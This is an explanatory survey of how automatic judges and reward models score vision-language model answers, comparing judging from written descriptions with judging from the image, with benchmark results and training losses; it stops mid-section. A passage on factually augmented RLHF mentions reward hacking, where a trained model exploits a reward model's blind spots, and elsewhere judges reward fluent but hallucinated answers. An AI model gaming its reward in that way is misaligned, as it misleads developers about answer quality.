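# Judging answers about images: written descriptions, direct viewing, or both

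## How a judge scores answers about an image

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. It might read a value off a chart, describe a street, or solve a geometry problem from the diagram. Developers need to know which of many thousands of replies are good. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers leave much of the rating to another model, called an automatic judge. The judge receives the question and the candidate answers and returns a score or a preference. It can view the image directly or work from a description that another model or a person has written.

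*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the image is a photograph of a park bench and the question asks for the park's name. Answer A states that the photograph does not show the name. Answer B gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on the bench, but there is no such inscription. Human annotators chose Answer A, but a vision-language model given the same photograph and grading instructions chose Answer B.

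Without the photograph, a judge can only compare how the two answers read, and Answer B reads better because it does what the question asked. With the photograph, the judge should be able to settle the choice by looking at the bench. A written description could also be enough, if its writer mentioned that no name is visible.

### Judges and reward models

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) defines a reward model as one that takes a prompt and one or more answers and scores or ranks the answers by human preferences such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. Developers mainly use the scores to pick the best of several generated answers to a question, which is called best-of-N selection, or to train another model.

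Two designs are common. A generative judge is a language model or vision-language model that writes its verdict as ordinary text, often after a few sentences of analysis. Anyone with access to a vision-language model can make one by writing a prompt, which is why benchmarks mostly test this kind. A scalar reward model has an extra output layer, called a regression head, that returns a single number. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) is one that accepts images.

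Training a scalar reward model takes pairs of answers that people have already compared. Write x for the prompt (the image and the question), a for the answer people preferred, b for the one they rejected, and r(x, a) for the number the model returns for answer a. *BaseReward* (2025) trains on the following loss, which *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) calls Bradley-Terry style, after a statistical model of paired comparisons:

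L = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss function subtracts the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score and converts the difference into a probability that the preferred answer wins. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and training lowers the average loss over all the pairs. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

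The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt doesn't change it. The scores therefore rank answers to the same prompt but are a poor measure of how good an answer is in absolute terms. The formula also doesn't require the score to depend on the image. If the preferred answers in the training data tend to be longer or more fluent, the model can reduce its loss by rewarding length and fluency. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) defines the resulting fault, "visual grounding failure", as beating chance even though the judge's distribution of scores stays roughly the same with or without the images. Generative judges can have this fault too.

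A judge can compare two answers side by side, or it can score each one alone and let the higher score decide. Separate scoring produces ties, and the rule for counting them affects the reported accuracy. If each tie counts as half a correct choice, frequent ties pull a judge's accuracy towards 50%. *VIEScore2* (2026) presents an evaluator that scores generated images one at a time. On 1,000 pairs of images made from text prompts, it gave both images the same score 415 times. Its accuracy under the half-credit rule was 57.4%, which implies about 63% on the pairs it scored differently.

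### Four arrangements

Developers can decide separately whether the judge gets the image and whether it gets a description, which makes four arrangements.

| | No description | With a description |
|---|---|---|
| **No image** | Blind judge: has only the question and the answers | Describe-then-judge: has the question, the answers and a text about the image |
| **With the image** | Native judge: has the question, the answers and the image | Native judge with a description: has all of these |

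The blind judge is mainly useful as a control. Its accuracy must come from the wording of the question and answers, plus general knowledge. Zou and colleagues subtract a judge's accuracy without the image from its accuracy with the image, and call the difference the image reliance score.

In describe-then-judge, only the describer has to process the image, so a developer can use a text-only language model as the judge. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this method. Its main experiment used native judges. On a sample of about 10% of the data (425 pairs, 612 single answers and 110 rankings), the researchers also withheld the image, and in a further run they replaced it with a detailed description by GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of the time. These experiments cover three of the four cells. Zou and colleagues ran blind judges, native judges and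 native judges with a caption, but not describe-then-judge. Combining the two studies to fill the grid is risky because the judges, the samples and the human labels all differ.

A judge's name does not always show its place in the grid. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) concerns models that answer a question about an image even when the image is blank or belongs to a different question. It uses a "text-only judge" and an "image-aware judge", but the image-aware judge receives captions instead of the images, so it belongs under describe-then-judge. The two judges often disagree. In one group of 190 responses, an off-the-shelf model had received the wrong image from the right subject area, and the image-aware judge found that the response acknowledged the problem. The text-only judge classed 134 of the 190 (70.5%) as "mirages", meaning answers that treat missing visual content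 as if it were present. When the image was blank, it classed 33 of 136 such responses (24.3%) as mirages. The two judges also work from different instructions, so the captions may not explain the whole gap. Readers need to know which judge graded these responses to interpret the grades.

### What the describer has in view

A description helps only if it covers the point on which the answers differ. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the describer knew when writing it.

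A generic description is based on the image alone. In one comparison, Zou and colleagues had the judging model caption the image, then judge the answers with both the caption and the image available. For the park bench, the caption did not mention whether the name was visible, and the judge still accepted Answer B.

A question-conditioned description comes from a describer that has also read the question. Zou and colleagues use a reference answer as the description. The judge first answers the question itself, then compares the two candidate answers with its own. In this example, the judge wrote that no sign gave the name of the park, and using that answer as a reference, it correctly picked Answer A.

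A candidate-conditioned description comes from a describer that sees the answers as well as the image. In BIRCH, a method that Zou and colleagues propose, the judge corrects whatever in each answer conflicts with the image. It also removes claims the image cannot support and explains why. It then merges the corrected answers into a single text, the anchor, and compares the original answers with it. In one example, an answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747. In the anchor, this becomes "a commercial airliner", with a note that the image does not confirm the exact model.

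Giving the describer the question or the candidate answers makes its description less reusable. A generic description works for every question about an image, a question-conditioned description works for every answer to one question, and a candidate-conditioned description must be rewritten for each new set of answers. A candidate-conditioned description may also repeat mistakes from the answers. Zou and colleagues show an anchor that kept a wrong figure from one of the candidates.

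Researchers take three broad positions. Some hold that text is enough. *VisionThink* (2025) uses a text-only judge, on the grounds that language models judge more accurately than vision-language models, hallucinate less, and cost less to run when they have no image to process. That judge compares each answer with a known correct one, which takes the place of a description, so the method only works when the question has a settled answer. Others hold that a judge that can see the image needs no description, because a separate describer adds another step where information can be lost. Scalar models such as *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* follow this design, as do most judges in the benchmarks below. A third group holds that a judge should use both. Kumar and colleagues built a judge that receives the images but must first write down what it observes in them. It then lists the claims in each answer,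 checks them against those observations, and finally assigns scores.

### The benchmarks and their metrics

Much of the evidence for and against these positions comes from four benchmarks. Each contains prompts, answers from various models, and human verdicts or verified labels showing which answer is better. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs on which the judge picks the answer that people preferred.

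Chance on this measure is 50%, whether the judge picks at random or always chooses the first answer in a randomly ordered pair. If the judge can also declare a tie and the human labels include ties, guessing evenly among the three options is right a third of the time.

**MLLM-as-a-Judge.** Chen and colleagues drew 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 existing datasets, which cover captioning, mathematics, charts, infographics, web pages, and reading text in photographs, among other things. Six vision-language models produced about 17,000 answers. Six of the authors labelled them independently, under instructions to ignore length and the names of the models. The benchmark then tests three tasks on separate groups of answers:

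- In scoring, the judge rates one answer from 1 to 5. The metric is the Pearson correlation with human ratings, which measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that gave every answer exactly one point too many would still get a perfect correlation.
- In pair comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Chen and colleagues report accuracy with ties included and again without them.
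- In batch ranking, the judge puts several answers in order from best to worst. The metric is a normalised edit distance between the judge's order and the human order, and lower is better. This is a fairly blunt instrument. With four answers, swapping the top two costs two edits, and so does swapping the best with the worst.

Later work has mostly compared only two answers at a time. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) identifies this as a gap in the newer multimodal benchmarks and provides 240 image prompts, each with eight answers ranked by annotators.

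Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) designed *VL-RewardBench* to be a harder benchmark. It has 1,250 pairs: 183 on general instructions, 749 on hallucination (claims about things that are missing from the image or differ from what it shows), and 318 on reasoning.

The general and hallucination pairs come from five existing preference datasets. Four small vision-language models judged each pair three times, with the order of the answers randomised, and the majority of the three runs counted as that model's verdict. Li and colleagues kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong. Human checkers then reduced these to 932 by removing pairs with a wrong label, pairs in which both answers were incorrect or differed only in style, and pairs with poor images or questions that required specialist knowledge.

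For the reasoning pairs, commercial models answered questions from two existing test sets, MMMU-Pro and MathVerse. Li and colleagues paired answers whose word counts differed by less than 10%, so that length would be a weak clue to which answer was better. GPT-4o drafted the preference labels, people verified them, and no ensemble of small judges filtered the pairs.

For the final results, each judge sees every pair five times in random order, and the majority verdict counts. Because hallucination makes up 60% of the benchmark, Li and colleagues report both overall accuracy and a macro average that gives the three categories equal weight. It is not always clear which of the two a published score is.

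The filter can lower a judge's score below the 50% expected from random guessing. It selected pairs that had misled four models, and a judge with similar habits will tend to choose the same wrong answers. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of those four models, scores 28.3% overall. It scores 19.1% on the hallucination pairs but 51.1%, about chance, on the unfiltered reasoning pairs. The filter also affects models that weren't part of it, and the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B scores only 32.8% on the hallucination pairs.

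When Li and colleagues sampled pairs at random, with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models scored above 95%, so a score of 45% on VL-RewardBench does not mean that a judge is worse than chance in ordinary use. Comparing two judges on the filtered pairs is still informative, though probably somewhat unfair to models closely related to the four used for filtering.

Multimodal RewardBench (Yasunaga and colleagues) has 5,211 triplets, each with a prompt that includes an image, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. It covers general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. For the knowledge and mathematics questions, the researchers sampled ten answers from a single model and paired a correct one with an incorrect one, so that a judge could not simply favour one model's style. Expert annotators then checked the working behind the correct answers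 and rejected about 40% of the examples for flawed reasoning. The researchers did not use an ensemble of judges to select difficult pairs, so chance accuracy of 50% is a natural floor.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) has four subtasks of 1,000 pairs each. Three concern generated images: making an image from text, editing an image, and producing text and images in sequence. Only the fourth, multimodal reasoning, resembles the question about the park bench, so an average over all four reflects how well a judge scores pictures as much as how well it scores answers.

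For the three generation subtasks, nine judges first compared every pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues discarded the pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Unlike the filter in VL-RewardBench, this one removes near-unanimous mistakes along with near-unanimous successes, so it does not deliberately collect cases that fool judges. Three annotators then rated each remaining pair, and their agreement was above 95% after contested pairs were removed. For the reasoning subtask, annotators checked responses individually, and a preferred response needed a correct answer and reasoning that all three annotators accepted. Each pair is scored once in each order and both verdicts count, so a judge that always picks the first answer gets exactly 50%.

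The human labels also limit these measurements. On a sample of 100 pairs from VL-RewardBench, agreement between annotators averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zou and colleagues found many labelling errors in both MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench. For example, on a question about how many tracks are visible in the snow, the answer labelled as better was that there is one, but the photograph plainly shows several. They corrected the errors they found before testing, so their accuracies on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable with figures based on the original labels.

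## The case for judging from a written description

Scoring answers about an image requires recognizing what the image shows and weighing the answers in light of that. Describe-then-judge lets a developer choose a different model or person for each task, so neither has to excel at both.

The method loses nothing if the description is complete in one respect. Write I for the image, D for the description, Q for the question, A and B for the two answers, and Y for the answer that people prefer. The condition is:

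P(Y | I, D, Q, A, B) = P(Y | D, Q, A, B)

This condition means that someone who has read the description would not revise their guess about the preferred answer after seeing the image. A description can omit nearly everything in the picture and still meet it, as in the park bench example.

Real descriptions meet the condition some of the time, so a developer has to trade coverage against the quality of the judge. Suppose the descriptions cover the deciding point in a share c of the pairs. The text judge is right with probability p on those pairs and with probability g on the others, which gives:

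accuracy = c·p + (1 − c)·g

For example, suppose p = 0.95, g = 0.5 and a native judge is 85% accurate. Descriptions that cover 90% of the pairs give an accuracy of 90.5%, which is higher than the native judge's. At 60% coverage the accuracy is 77%, which is lower. The two are equally accurate at about 78% coverage. The value of g can also drop below 0.5, because a false answer often reads better than an honest one.

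The case for text therefore rests on two claims: that language models weigh answers better than native judges do, and that a careful describer can bring c close to 1. The second is harder to defend. For instance, *VisuLogic* (2025), a test of visual reasoning, reports that GPT-4o struggled with the details when describing images for text-only models, even though it was given the question.

### Captions in place of images

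In 2023, developers who wanted the strongest available judge had to give it text instead of images. OpenAI had reported that its language model GPT-4 could process images, but had not yet released that version.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, and compared it with text-only GPT-4. GPT-4 rates a model's answer alongside one that text-only GPT-4 wrote, and the score is the first rating as a percentage of the second. LLaVA scored 85.1% on a synthetic test set. LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), a small benchmark of 60 questions about 24 images, uses the same kind of score. A score above 100% means that GPT-4 rated the answers of the model that saw the image higher.

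The benchmark is still in use, though its original judge no longer is. *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) uses the 60 questions, while *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) gives the 24 images to GPT-4V and has it compare the answers directly.

Bitton, Bansal and colleagues (2023) put much more work into the descriptions in *VisIT-Bench*, a benchmark of 592 instructions. One instruction asks for a country song title based on the words printed on a jeep's wheel cover. Crowdworkers saw the image and the instruction, and wrote a caption detailed enough for someone to carry out the instruction from the text alone. The jeep caption includes the full inscription. Question-conditioned descriptions like these, written by people, are probably the best input a text judge could have.

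GPT-4 then received the caption, the instruction and two answers, reasoned step by step, and picked the better answer. It judged every pair in both orders. Bitton and colleagues tested it on 690 pairs of model answers, each judged by five crowdworkers. On the 336 pairs where all five agreed, GPT-4 matched them 93% of the time. The best of the older metrics, which measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, agreed with them 80% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer did so 60% of the time. GPT-4 also ranked seven systems in the same order as the human judges.

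The 93% is impressive, but it covers just under half of the pairs, and those on which five people agree are presumably the easy ones. The experiment also had no comparison with a model that viewed the images directly. Good captions did not prevent bias in the judge either. People preferred answers from the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA to the benchmark's reference answers in 26% of comparisons, while GPT-4 did so in only 19%. GPT-4 had written those reference answers, and Bitton and colleagues suspect that it favours text like its own.

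*TouchStone* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to 908 questions, ranging from recognising landmarks to writing poems. People wrote and checked a detailed annotation of each image. GPT-4 used the annotation to write a reference answer, and used it again when scoring a model's answer against that reference. One image shows a piece of beef with labels for the direction of the grain and the direction to slice. GPT-4 gave 8 points to an answer that said to cut perpendicular to the grain. It gave 5 to an answer that recommended smaller pieces and mentioned a ruler in the picture, partly because the annotation mentions no ruler.

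The example shows how a judge that cannot see the image can still catch a hallucination, by treating anything the annotation omits as absent from the image. This works only if the annotator was thorough. If the image had contained a ruler that the annotator left out, the judge would have penalised a true statement.

Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on 600 answers from three models. GPT-4's scores were consistent with the human verdict 72.2% of the time, while the people were consistent with one another 78.4% of the time. These rates are close, but agreement was lower for the better models. They infer that stronger models will need stronger judges, so the 72.2% is a poor guide to how well the same set-up would judge today's answers.

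Captions have also been used to train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, so the model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that their reward model, built from a vision-language model that had trouble matching text to images, sometimes missed hallucinations. They therefore gave it five human captions of each photograph alongside the image, during both training and use. For some questions, they gave it written explanations of the correct answer instead of captions.

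The smaller of Sun and colleagues' two models rose from 86.3 to 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench after this training. That gain reflects the whole procedure, which also penalised long answers and wrong choices on questions with a known answer. The reward model also still received the image, so the result supports adding a description more directly than it supports removing the image.

### Cost, reuse and inspection

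A native judge processes the image every time it scores an answer. With describe-then-judge, the describer processes the image once, and the judge reads the description each time it scores an answer. If writing the description takes k units of compute and each verdict from text takes s fewer units than a verdict from the image, describe-then-judge uses less compute overall after more than k/s verdicts.

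Suppose a model encodes an image as 1,000 tokens, the units in which it processes its input, and the description takes up 250. Each verdict then saves 750 tokens. If writing the description takes as much compute as reading 1,500 tokens, the savings from two verdicts offset it. A very long or candidate-conditioned description can eliminate the savings.

Benchmarks and training runs need far more than two verdicts per image. By late September 2023, Bitton and colleagues had run 31,735 automatic comparisons using captions for 592 instructions. Each comparison took two GPT-4 queries, for a total of 63,470, so each instruction's captions were used about 107 times on average. Crowdworkers earned $18 an hour writing the captions, but adding another model to the ranking required no new ones. Bai and colleagues distribute their annotations in the same file as the questions, so a developer with a new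 model adds its 908 answers and runs a script.

When every verdict relies on the same description, repeating the judgement can't remove an error in that description. Models that answer the question correctly lose points, and models that make the describer's mistake gain them. A native judge, by contrast, may misread an image on one occasion and read it correctly on the next, so repeating its verdicts can average out some mistakes.

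When a text judge reaches the wrong verdict, a developer can read the description it used to find the error and fix it. A false statement in the description suggests the describer caused the error. If the description is accurate and contains the deciding fact, the judge is at fault. A native judge's written reasoning offers some of the same help, but the model produces it as part of reaching a verdict and may not list everything that influenced the choice.

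The crowdworkers for VisIT-Bench reached a similar conclusion, but about GPT-4's answers rather than its verdicts. GPT-4 followed each instruction using only the caption, and the crowdworkers checked its answers. They accepted 87.3% of the answers, blamed the caption for 4.0% and blamed GPT-4 for 7.7%. For instructions about several images, they blamed the caption for 6.0% and GPT-4 for 30.0%. Better captions would have helped little with those instructions, because most of the failures came from GPT-4.

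Accuracy also depended on the source of the captions. In a test on 150 instructions, GPT-4 answered 91% correctly from the crowdworkers' captions, but only 31% from generic captions by BLIP-2, a captioning model of the time. Automatic, generic descriptions may therefore bring savings without the accuracy of careful descriptions written with the question in mind.

The judge also needs no training on images. A developer can prompt an existing language model, as Bitton and colleagues did, or put the description where a text-only reward model expects the user's prompt. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 human preferences, at a cost of $3,000, to train a reward model that accepts images. When a better language model comes out, the developer can use it to judge from the existing descriptions, and can also improve the describer without changing the judge. But a scalar reward model trained on ordinary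 conversations has not learned to check an answer against a description, and may simply reward good prose.

### The "vision expert" experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the method on five judges, using the 10% sample from MLLM-as-a-Judge. They call the source of the descriptions a "vision expert". Three of the judges, LLaMA-2-70b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5, are language models that cannot process images. The other two, GPT-4V and Gemini, can process images but received only text.

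Each cell below gives the blind judge's result first, then the result with a description. Higher is better for scoring and pairs, and lower is better for ranking.

| Judge | Scoring (correlation with people) | Pairs without ties (accuracy) | Ranking (edit distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70b | 0.126 → 0.060 | 0.537 → 0.550 | 0.583 → 0.643 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 0.151 → 0.054 | 0.731 → 0.543 | 0.546 → 0.603 |
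| GPT-3.5 | 0.223 → 0.154 | 0.644 → 0.591 | 0.504 → 0.473 |
| GPT-4V | 0.299 → 0.435 | 0.868 → 0.878 | 0.394 → 0.400 |
| Gemini | 0.108 → 0.120 | 0.758 → 0.785 | 0.470 → 0.472 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that descriptions significantly improve language models as judges of answers about images, citing a correlation of 0.435 for GPT-4V. But for all three models that cannot process images, the correlation with human scores went down.

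Descriptions helped the text-only models little more on the other tasks. With ties included, a description raised LLaMA-2's accuracy on pairs from 0.374 to 0.404, but lowered Mixtral's from 0.478 to 0.374 and GPT-3.5's from 0.459 to 0.453. Across all three models, on scoring, ranking and both ways of counting pairs, a description helped in three of the twelve comparisons and hurt in nine.

Some of these changes may be noise. With about 600 answers, a correlation near zero has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so a drop from 0.126 to 0.060 is weak evidence of harm. Mixtral's fall of almost 19 percentage points on pairs without ties is harder to explain as noise. The extra text may have interfered with its judgments or changed which pairs it called ties, but the totals are not enough to tell. The results do not support the general claim that descriptions help text-only judges.

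GPT-4V's gain in scoring is large enough to take seriously. A model trained on images may make better use of text about them, or GPT-4V may simply have been the most capable language model of the five. Gemini also processes images and gained only 0.012, which suggests that training on images is not enough. If general capability made the difference, a strong text-only model should benefit too, which supports describe-then-judge. The GPT-4 results in VisIT-Bench and TouchStone fit that explanation, although neither study measured how well GPT-4 did without the captions.

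Chen and colleagues also point out that, on pairs without ties, judges with descriptions did better than judges usually do with images. GPT-4V's accuracy was 0.878 with a description, against 0.773 with images over all 14 datasets, or 0.806 over the ten in the original collection. But it scored 0.868 with neither image nor description, so nearly all of its advantage over the judge with images came from something other than the description.

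Differences between the samples probably explain part of it. The test with images covered 8,256 pairs, while this one covered 425. The blind GPT-4V also returned verdicts on only 355 of those 425 pairs, but on all of them when it had descriptions. If the 70 missing pairs were harder than average, the blind score is too high and the table understates how much the description helped.

On the remaining measures, GPT-4V did better with the images. Its correlation in scoring was 0.490 with images and 0.435 with descriptions, and its accuracy on pairs including ties was 0.636 against 0.544. In ranking, its edit distance was 0.361 against 0.400. These comparisons have the same mismatch between samples, but they make it hard to treat the single result on pairs without ties as evidence that text is better.

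The paper is also inconsistent about which model wrote the descriptions. The section on experimental settings names GPT-4V, but the discussion of the results names LLaMA-70b, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 as the models chosen "to provide descriptions". The second statement is probably a mistake, because those three models cannot see images and appear in the results as judges. If GPT-4V wrote the descriptions, it was judging from its own text while the other four models were judging from GPT-4V's, which could have contributed to its gain.

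None of these experiments used VL-RewardBench, where most pairs had already misled four native judges. They therefore don't show whether a capable text judge with a good description would avoid those mistakes.

### A caption-reading judge in 2026

The reasons for using text have changed since 2023, when developers were choosing between a strong text-only judge and a weaker one that could process images. Now they can choose which input to give the same model. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as its judge, which can process images, but gives it captions in the main experiments.

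The study trains models to decline instead of producing mirages, so its judge needs information about what each model was shown. Suppose the question concerns a chest X-ray, but the model receives a picture of a whiteboard. A response that describes a lung is a mirage, while one that describes the whiteboard reports what is there. A few words about the image are usually enough to tell the two apart, so even a short description can give the judge nearly everything it needs for this task.

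The researchers collected 19,340 captions. The 4,751 blank images share a single caption. For the remaining 14,589, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B wrote a noun phrase of at most twelve words naming the type of image and its main subject. The researchers instructed it to leave out findings, diagnoses and any text in the picture. For 8,071 of the images, it also received up to eight other questions about the same image, with their answers, as clues to what the image was. It never received the question that the benchmark asks.

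One author checked 300 captions against their images and corrected the faulty ones. Because many images appear more than once, this covered 1,063 entries, only about 7% of those with non-blank images. Sixteen of the 1,063 received a correction, and the researchers used the 13,526 unchecked entries as the model wrote them. An automatic check found that 2,332 captions repeated an answer to some question about their image, and the researchers kept these because the answer is often just the image's subject. But they used the same collection for the whole study, including 60,000 responses from the 15 models trained with the final method.

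To find out whether the captions affected the verdicts, the researchers repeated part of the judging with the images in place of the captions. They kept the judge, instructions and responses the same, which gave them the comparison that Chen and colleagues lacked. Over 12,000 responses to blank or wrong images, the two sets of verdicts agreed 97.9% of the time. Agreement was 99.8% for blank images and 98.3% for images from another subject area. It fell to 95.5% for wrong images from the right subject area, where a twelve-word caption is least likely to distinguish two pictures.

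The judge found a mirage only when given the caption in 162 cases and only when given the image in 93, so captions raised the overall mirage rate slightly, from 31.6% to 32.2%. They made almost no difference to the study's main result, the fall in the mirage rate after training, which was 39.3 percentage points with captions and 38.8 with images. All 12,000 responses came from versions of one model, and the researchers did not repeat the test for questions shown with the correct image.

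Agreement with people was lower. Two annotators labelled 420 responses while looking at the images, and a third person settled their disagreements. After weighting to match the full set of responses, the judge's agreement with these labels was 0.628 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.71 between the two annotators. The judge caught 95.7% of the mirages that people found, but only 60.4% of the responses it flagged were mirages according to the human labels. Its estimate of the mirage rate was therefore 39.0%, compared with 24.6% from the human labels.

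The captions are probably not the main cause of that gap, because GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, reached a kappa of 0.788 with the same captions. Much of the difference came from garbled or empty responses, which were not mirages under the human labels but were under GPT-5.5's rule. When the researchers changed the human labels to count these responses as mirages, GPT-5.5's kappa rose to 0.837 and GPT-4o-mini's fell to 0.63. Using images instead of captions would not have settled how to classify these responses.

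## The case for judges that view the image

A describer usually has to choose what to write without knowing which detail will distinguish the two answers, while a judge that views the image has the image and both answers at once. If one answer mentions a bus at the edge of a street scene, the judge can look for the bus. When the image contains the detail that decides between the answers, the judge has that detail in its input, although it may still misread it.

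A native judge also doesn't inherit a describer's mistakes, and a majority vote over several verdicts can remove some of its own.

Voting helps only on pairs where the judge is right more often than wrong. If each verdict is independent and has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 15 verdicts is right 79% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right 21% of the time. Li and colleagues found both effects on VL-RewardBench. Going from one vote to seven raised GPT-4o's macro average from 60.3% to 62.7%. Qwen2-VL-72B gets most of the pairs wrong, and going from one vote to five lowered its score by 1.7 points.

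A native judge is also simpler to train. A developer can train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, adjusting every part of the model between the image and the score. In describe-then-judge, the written description separates the two models, so the judge's loss doesn't directly correct the describer for the omission that led to a wrong verdict.

Developers often use only part of this freedom. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *You Only Judge Once* both train the language model and a new scoring layer. They don't change the visual encoder, which converts the image into a form the language model can process. This training can teach a judge to make better use of what the encoder supplies, but it can't restore detail that the encoder has lost.

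### Accuracy on VL-RewardBench since 2024

Early judges that view the image had only modest scores. When Li and colleagues tested 16 models in 2024, the best macro averages were 62.5% for Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro and 62.4% for GPT-4o. Qwen2-VL-72B, a large open model, reached 43.0%. The benchmark's filter makes these scores lower than they would be in ordinary use, but the ranking was still useful. When six judges each chose among eight answers to questions from MMMU-Pro, those with higher benchmark scores generally chose better. GPT-4o's choices raised one model's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5%.

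Li and colleagues also tested critic training, which trains a vision-language model on examples of judging. They compared LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter model, with two versions trained this way. The version that scores answers separately gained 14.7 points, reaching 52.9%, and the version that compares two answers gained 9.2 points, reaching 47.4%. Separate scoring did better on hallucination, while direct comparison did better on reasoning.

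In 2025, several small trained judges surpassed GPT-4o's 2024 score. In January, the scalar model *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* matched GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 65.8%. Three later judges were all built on the same open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which makes them useful to compare.

Skywork-VL Reward is a scalar model. Wang and colleagues trained it with a Bradley-Terry style loss on about 190,000 pairs of answers, roughly 70% of them about images. They used only the image pairs at first and then added the text-only pairs.

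R1-Reward is a generative judge that Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained on 200,000 pairs. GPT-4o first wrote a comparison for each pair, and the model learned to imitate these. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the harder pairs, on which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts or had failed three times. The model writes a comparison, picks an answer, and receives this reward:

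reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term on the right is 0 or 1. The result is 1 if the verdict matches the preference label. Consistency is 1 if a second model finds that the verdict follows from the written comparison, and format is 1 if the output has the required layout. With the required layout, a correct and consistent verdict scores 2, a correct but inconsistent one scores 1.5, and a wrong one scores 0.5.

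The consistency term addresses a fault that Zhang and colleagues saw during training, when the model's written comparison would favor the second answer but the model would then choose the first. Because the term multiplies the result, the model earns no reward for consistency when its choice is wrong. But no term checks whether the written comparison describes the image correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also had to keep the training stable. Late in training, nearly all the verdicts in a batch may be right, for example 255 out of 256. Standard normalisation then puts the wrong one about 16 standard deviations below the mean, and the resulting update can damage the model. They therefore discard values more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the model learns nothing from that one mistake.

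*MR. Judge* (Pi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) treats judging as a multiple-choice question. A model inserts an error, such as a misread label or a false reasoning step, into a good answer. The judge must then pick the best of two to four answers.

The finished MR. Judge views the image and needs no description, but its training used descriptions. A text-only reasoning model read a description of each image and a hint about the right answer, then wrote an argument for that answer. Pi and colleagues edited these arguments to refer to "the image" instead of "the image description", and used them to prepare the judge for reinforcement learning. This preparation raised overall accuracy from 72.7% to 75.5%.

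All figures below are percentages on VL-RewardBench. The row for untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 43.4 | 42.0 | 63.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| R1-Reward | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
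| MR. Judge-7B | 68.7 | 83.2 | 61.4 | 75.5 | 71.1 |

Voting raises the last two further. R1-Reward reaches 76.5% overall with 15 votes, and MR. Judge reaches 79.5% with ten. Zhang and colleagues also note that for almost every pair, at least one of R1-Reward's 15 verdicts is right, and infer that the model could potentially classify every pair correctly. This is weak evidence, because 15 coin flips would give at least one right verdict more than 99.9% of the time.

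The three trained judges are far better than their starting model on hallucination, but not clearly better on reasoning. None of them matches GPT-4o's 70.5% on reasoning with a single verdict. GPT-4o may have had an advantage, since it drafted the labels for the reasoning pairs and wrote some of the answers, and its score is based on the majority of five votes.

Familiarity with the data may explain part of the gain on the other two categories. R1-Reward's training data came partly from four of the five collections that supplied those pairs, and Skywork-VL Reward's came partly from one. Familiarity is probably not the whole explanation, because R1-Reward also scored 82.2% on the original Multimodal RewardBench, against 70.8% for GPT-4o, and Zhang and colleagues report minimal overlap between that benchmark and their training data. MR. Judge also did well on hallucination after training on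 newly made errors, although one of the five collections made its rejected answers by inserting errors too.

Papers also differ in how they calculate scores. Pi and colleagues warn that an early scoring script mixed up some general and hallucination pairs. R1-Reward's results may have a similar problem, because its three category scores, weighted by the published category sizes, average 77.2%, while its reported overall score is 71.9%.

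Baselines vary even more. For untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pi and colleagues report a macro average of 45.7%, Wang and colleagues report 49.5%, and *You Only Judge Once* reports 66.7%. Training appears to add about 20 to 26 points for the three trained judges when compared with the lower two figures, but less than five when compared with the highest. Differences in prompts, voting and benchmark version could all contribute, so comparisons within one study are much safer than those between studies.

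### Scoring several answers in one pass

A conventional scalar model processes the image again for every answer. The model in *You Only Judge Once* instead receives the image, the question and all the answers in one sequence, with a special marker between answers. It takes its internal representation at the last token of each answer, and a small network converts each representation into a score. For N answers with scores r₁ to r_N, the training loss is:

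L = −log( exp(r_best) / (exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_N)) )

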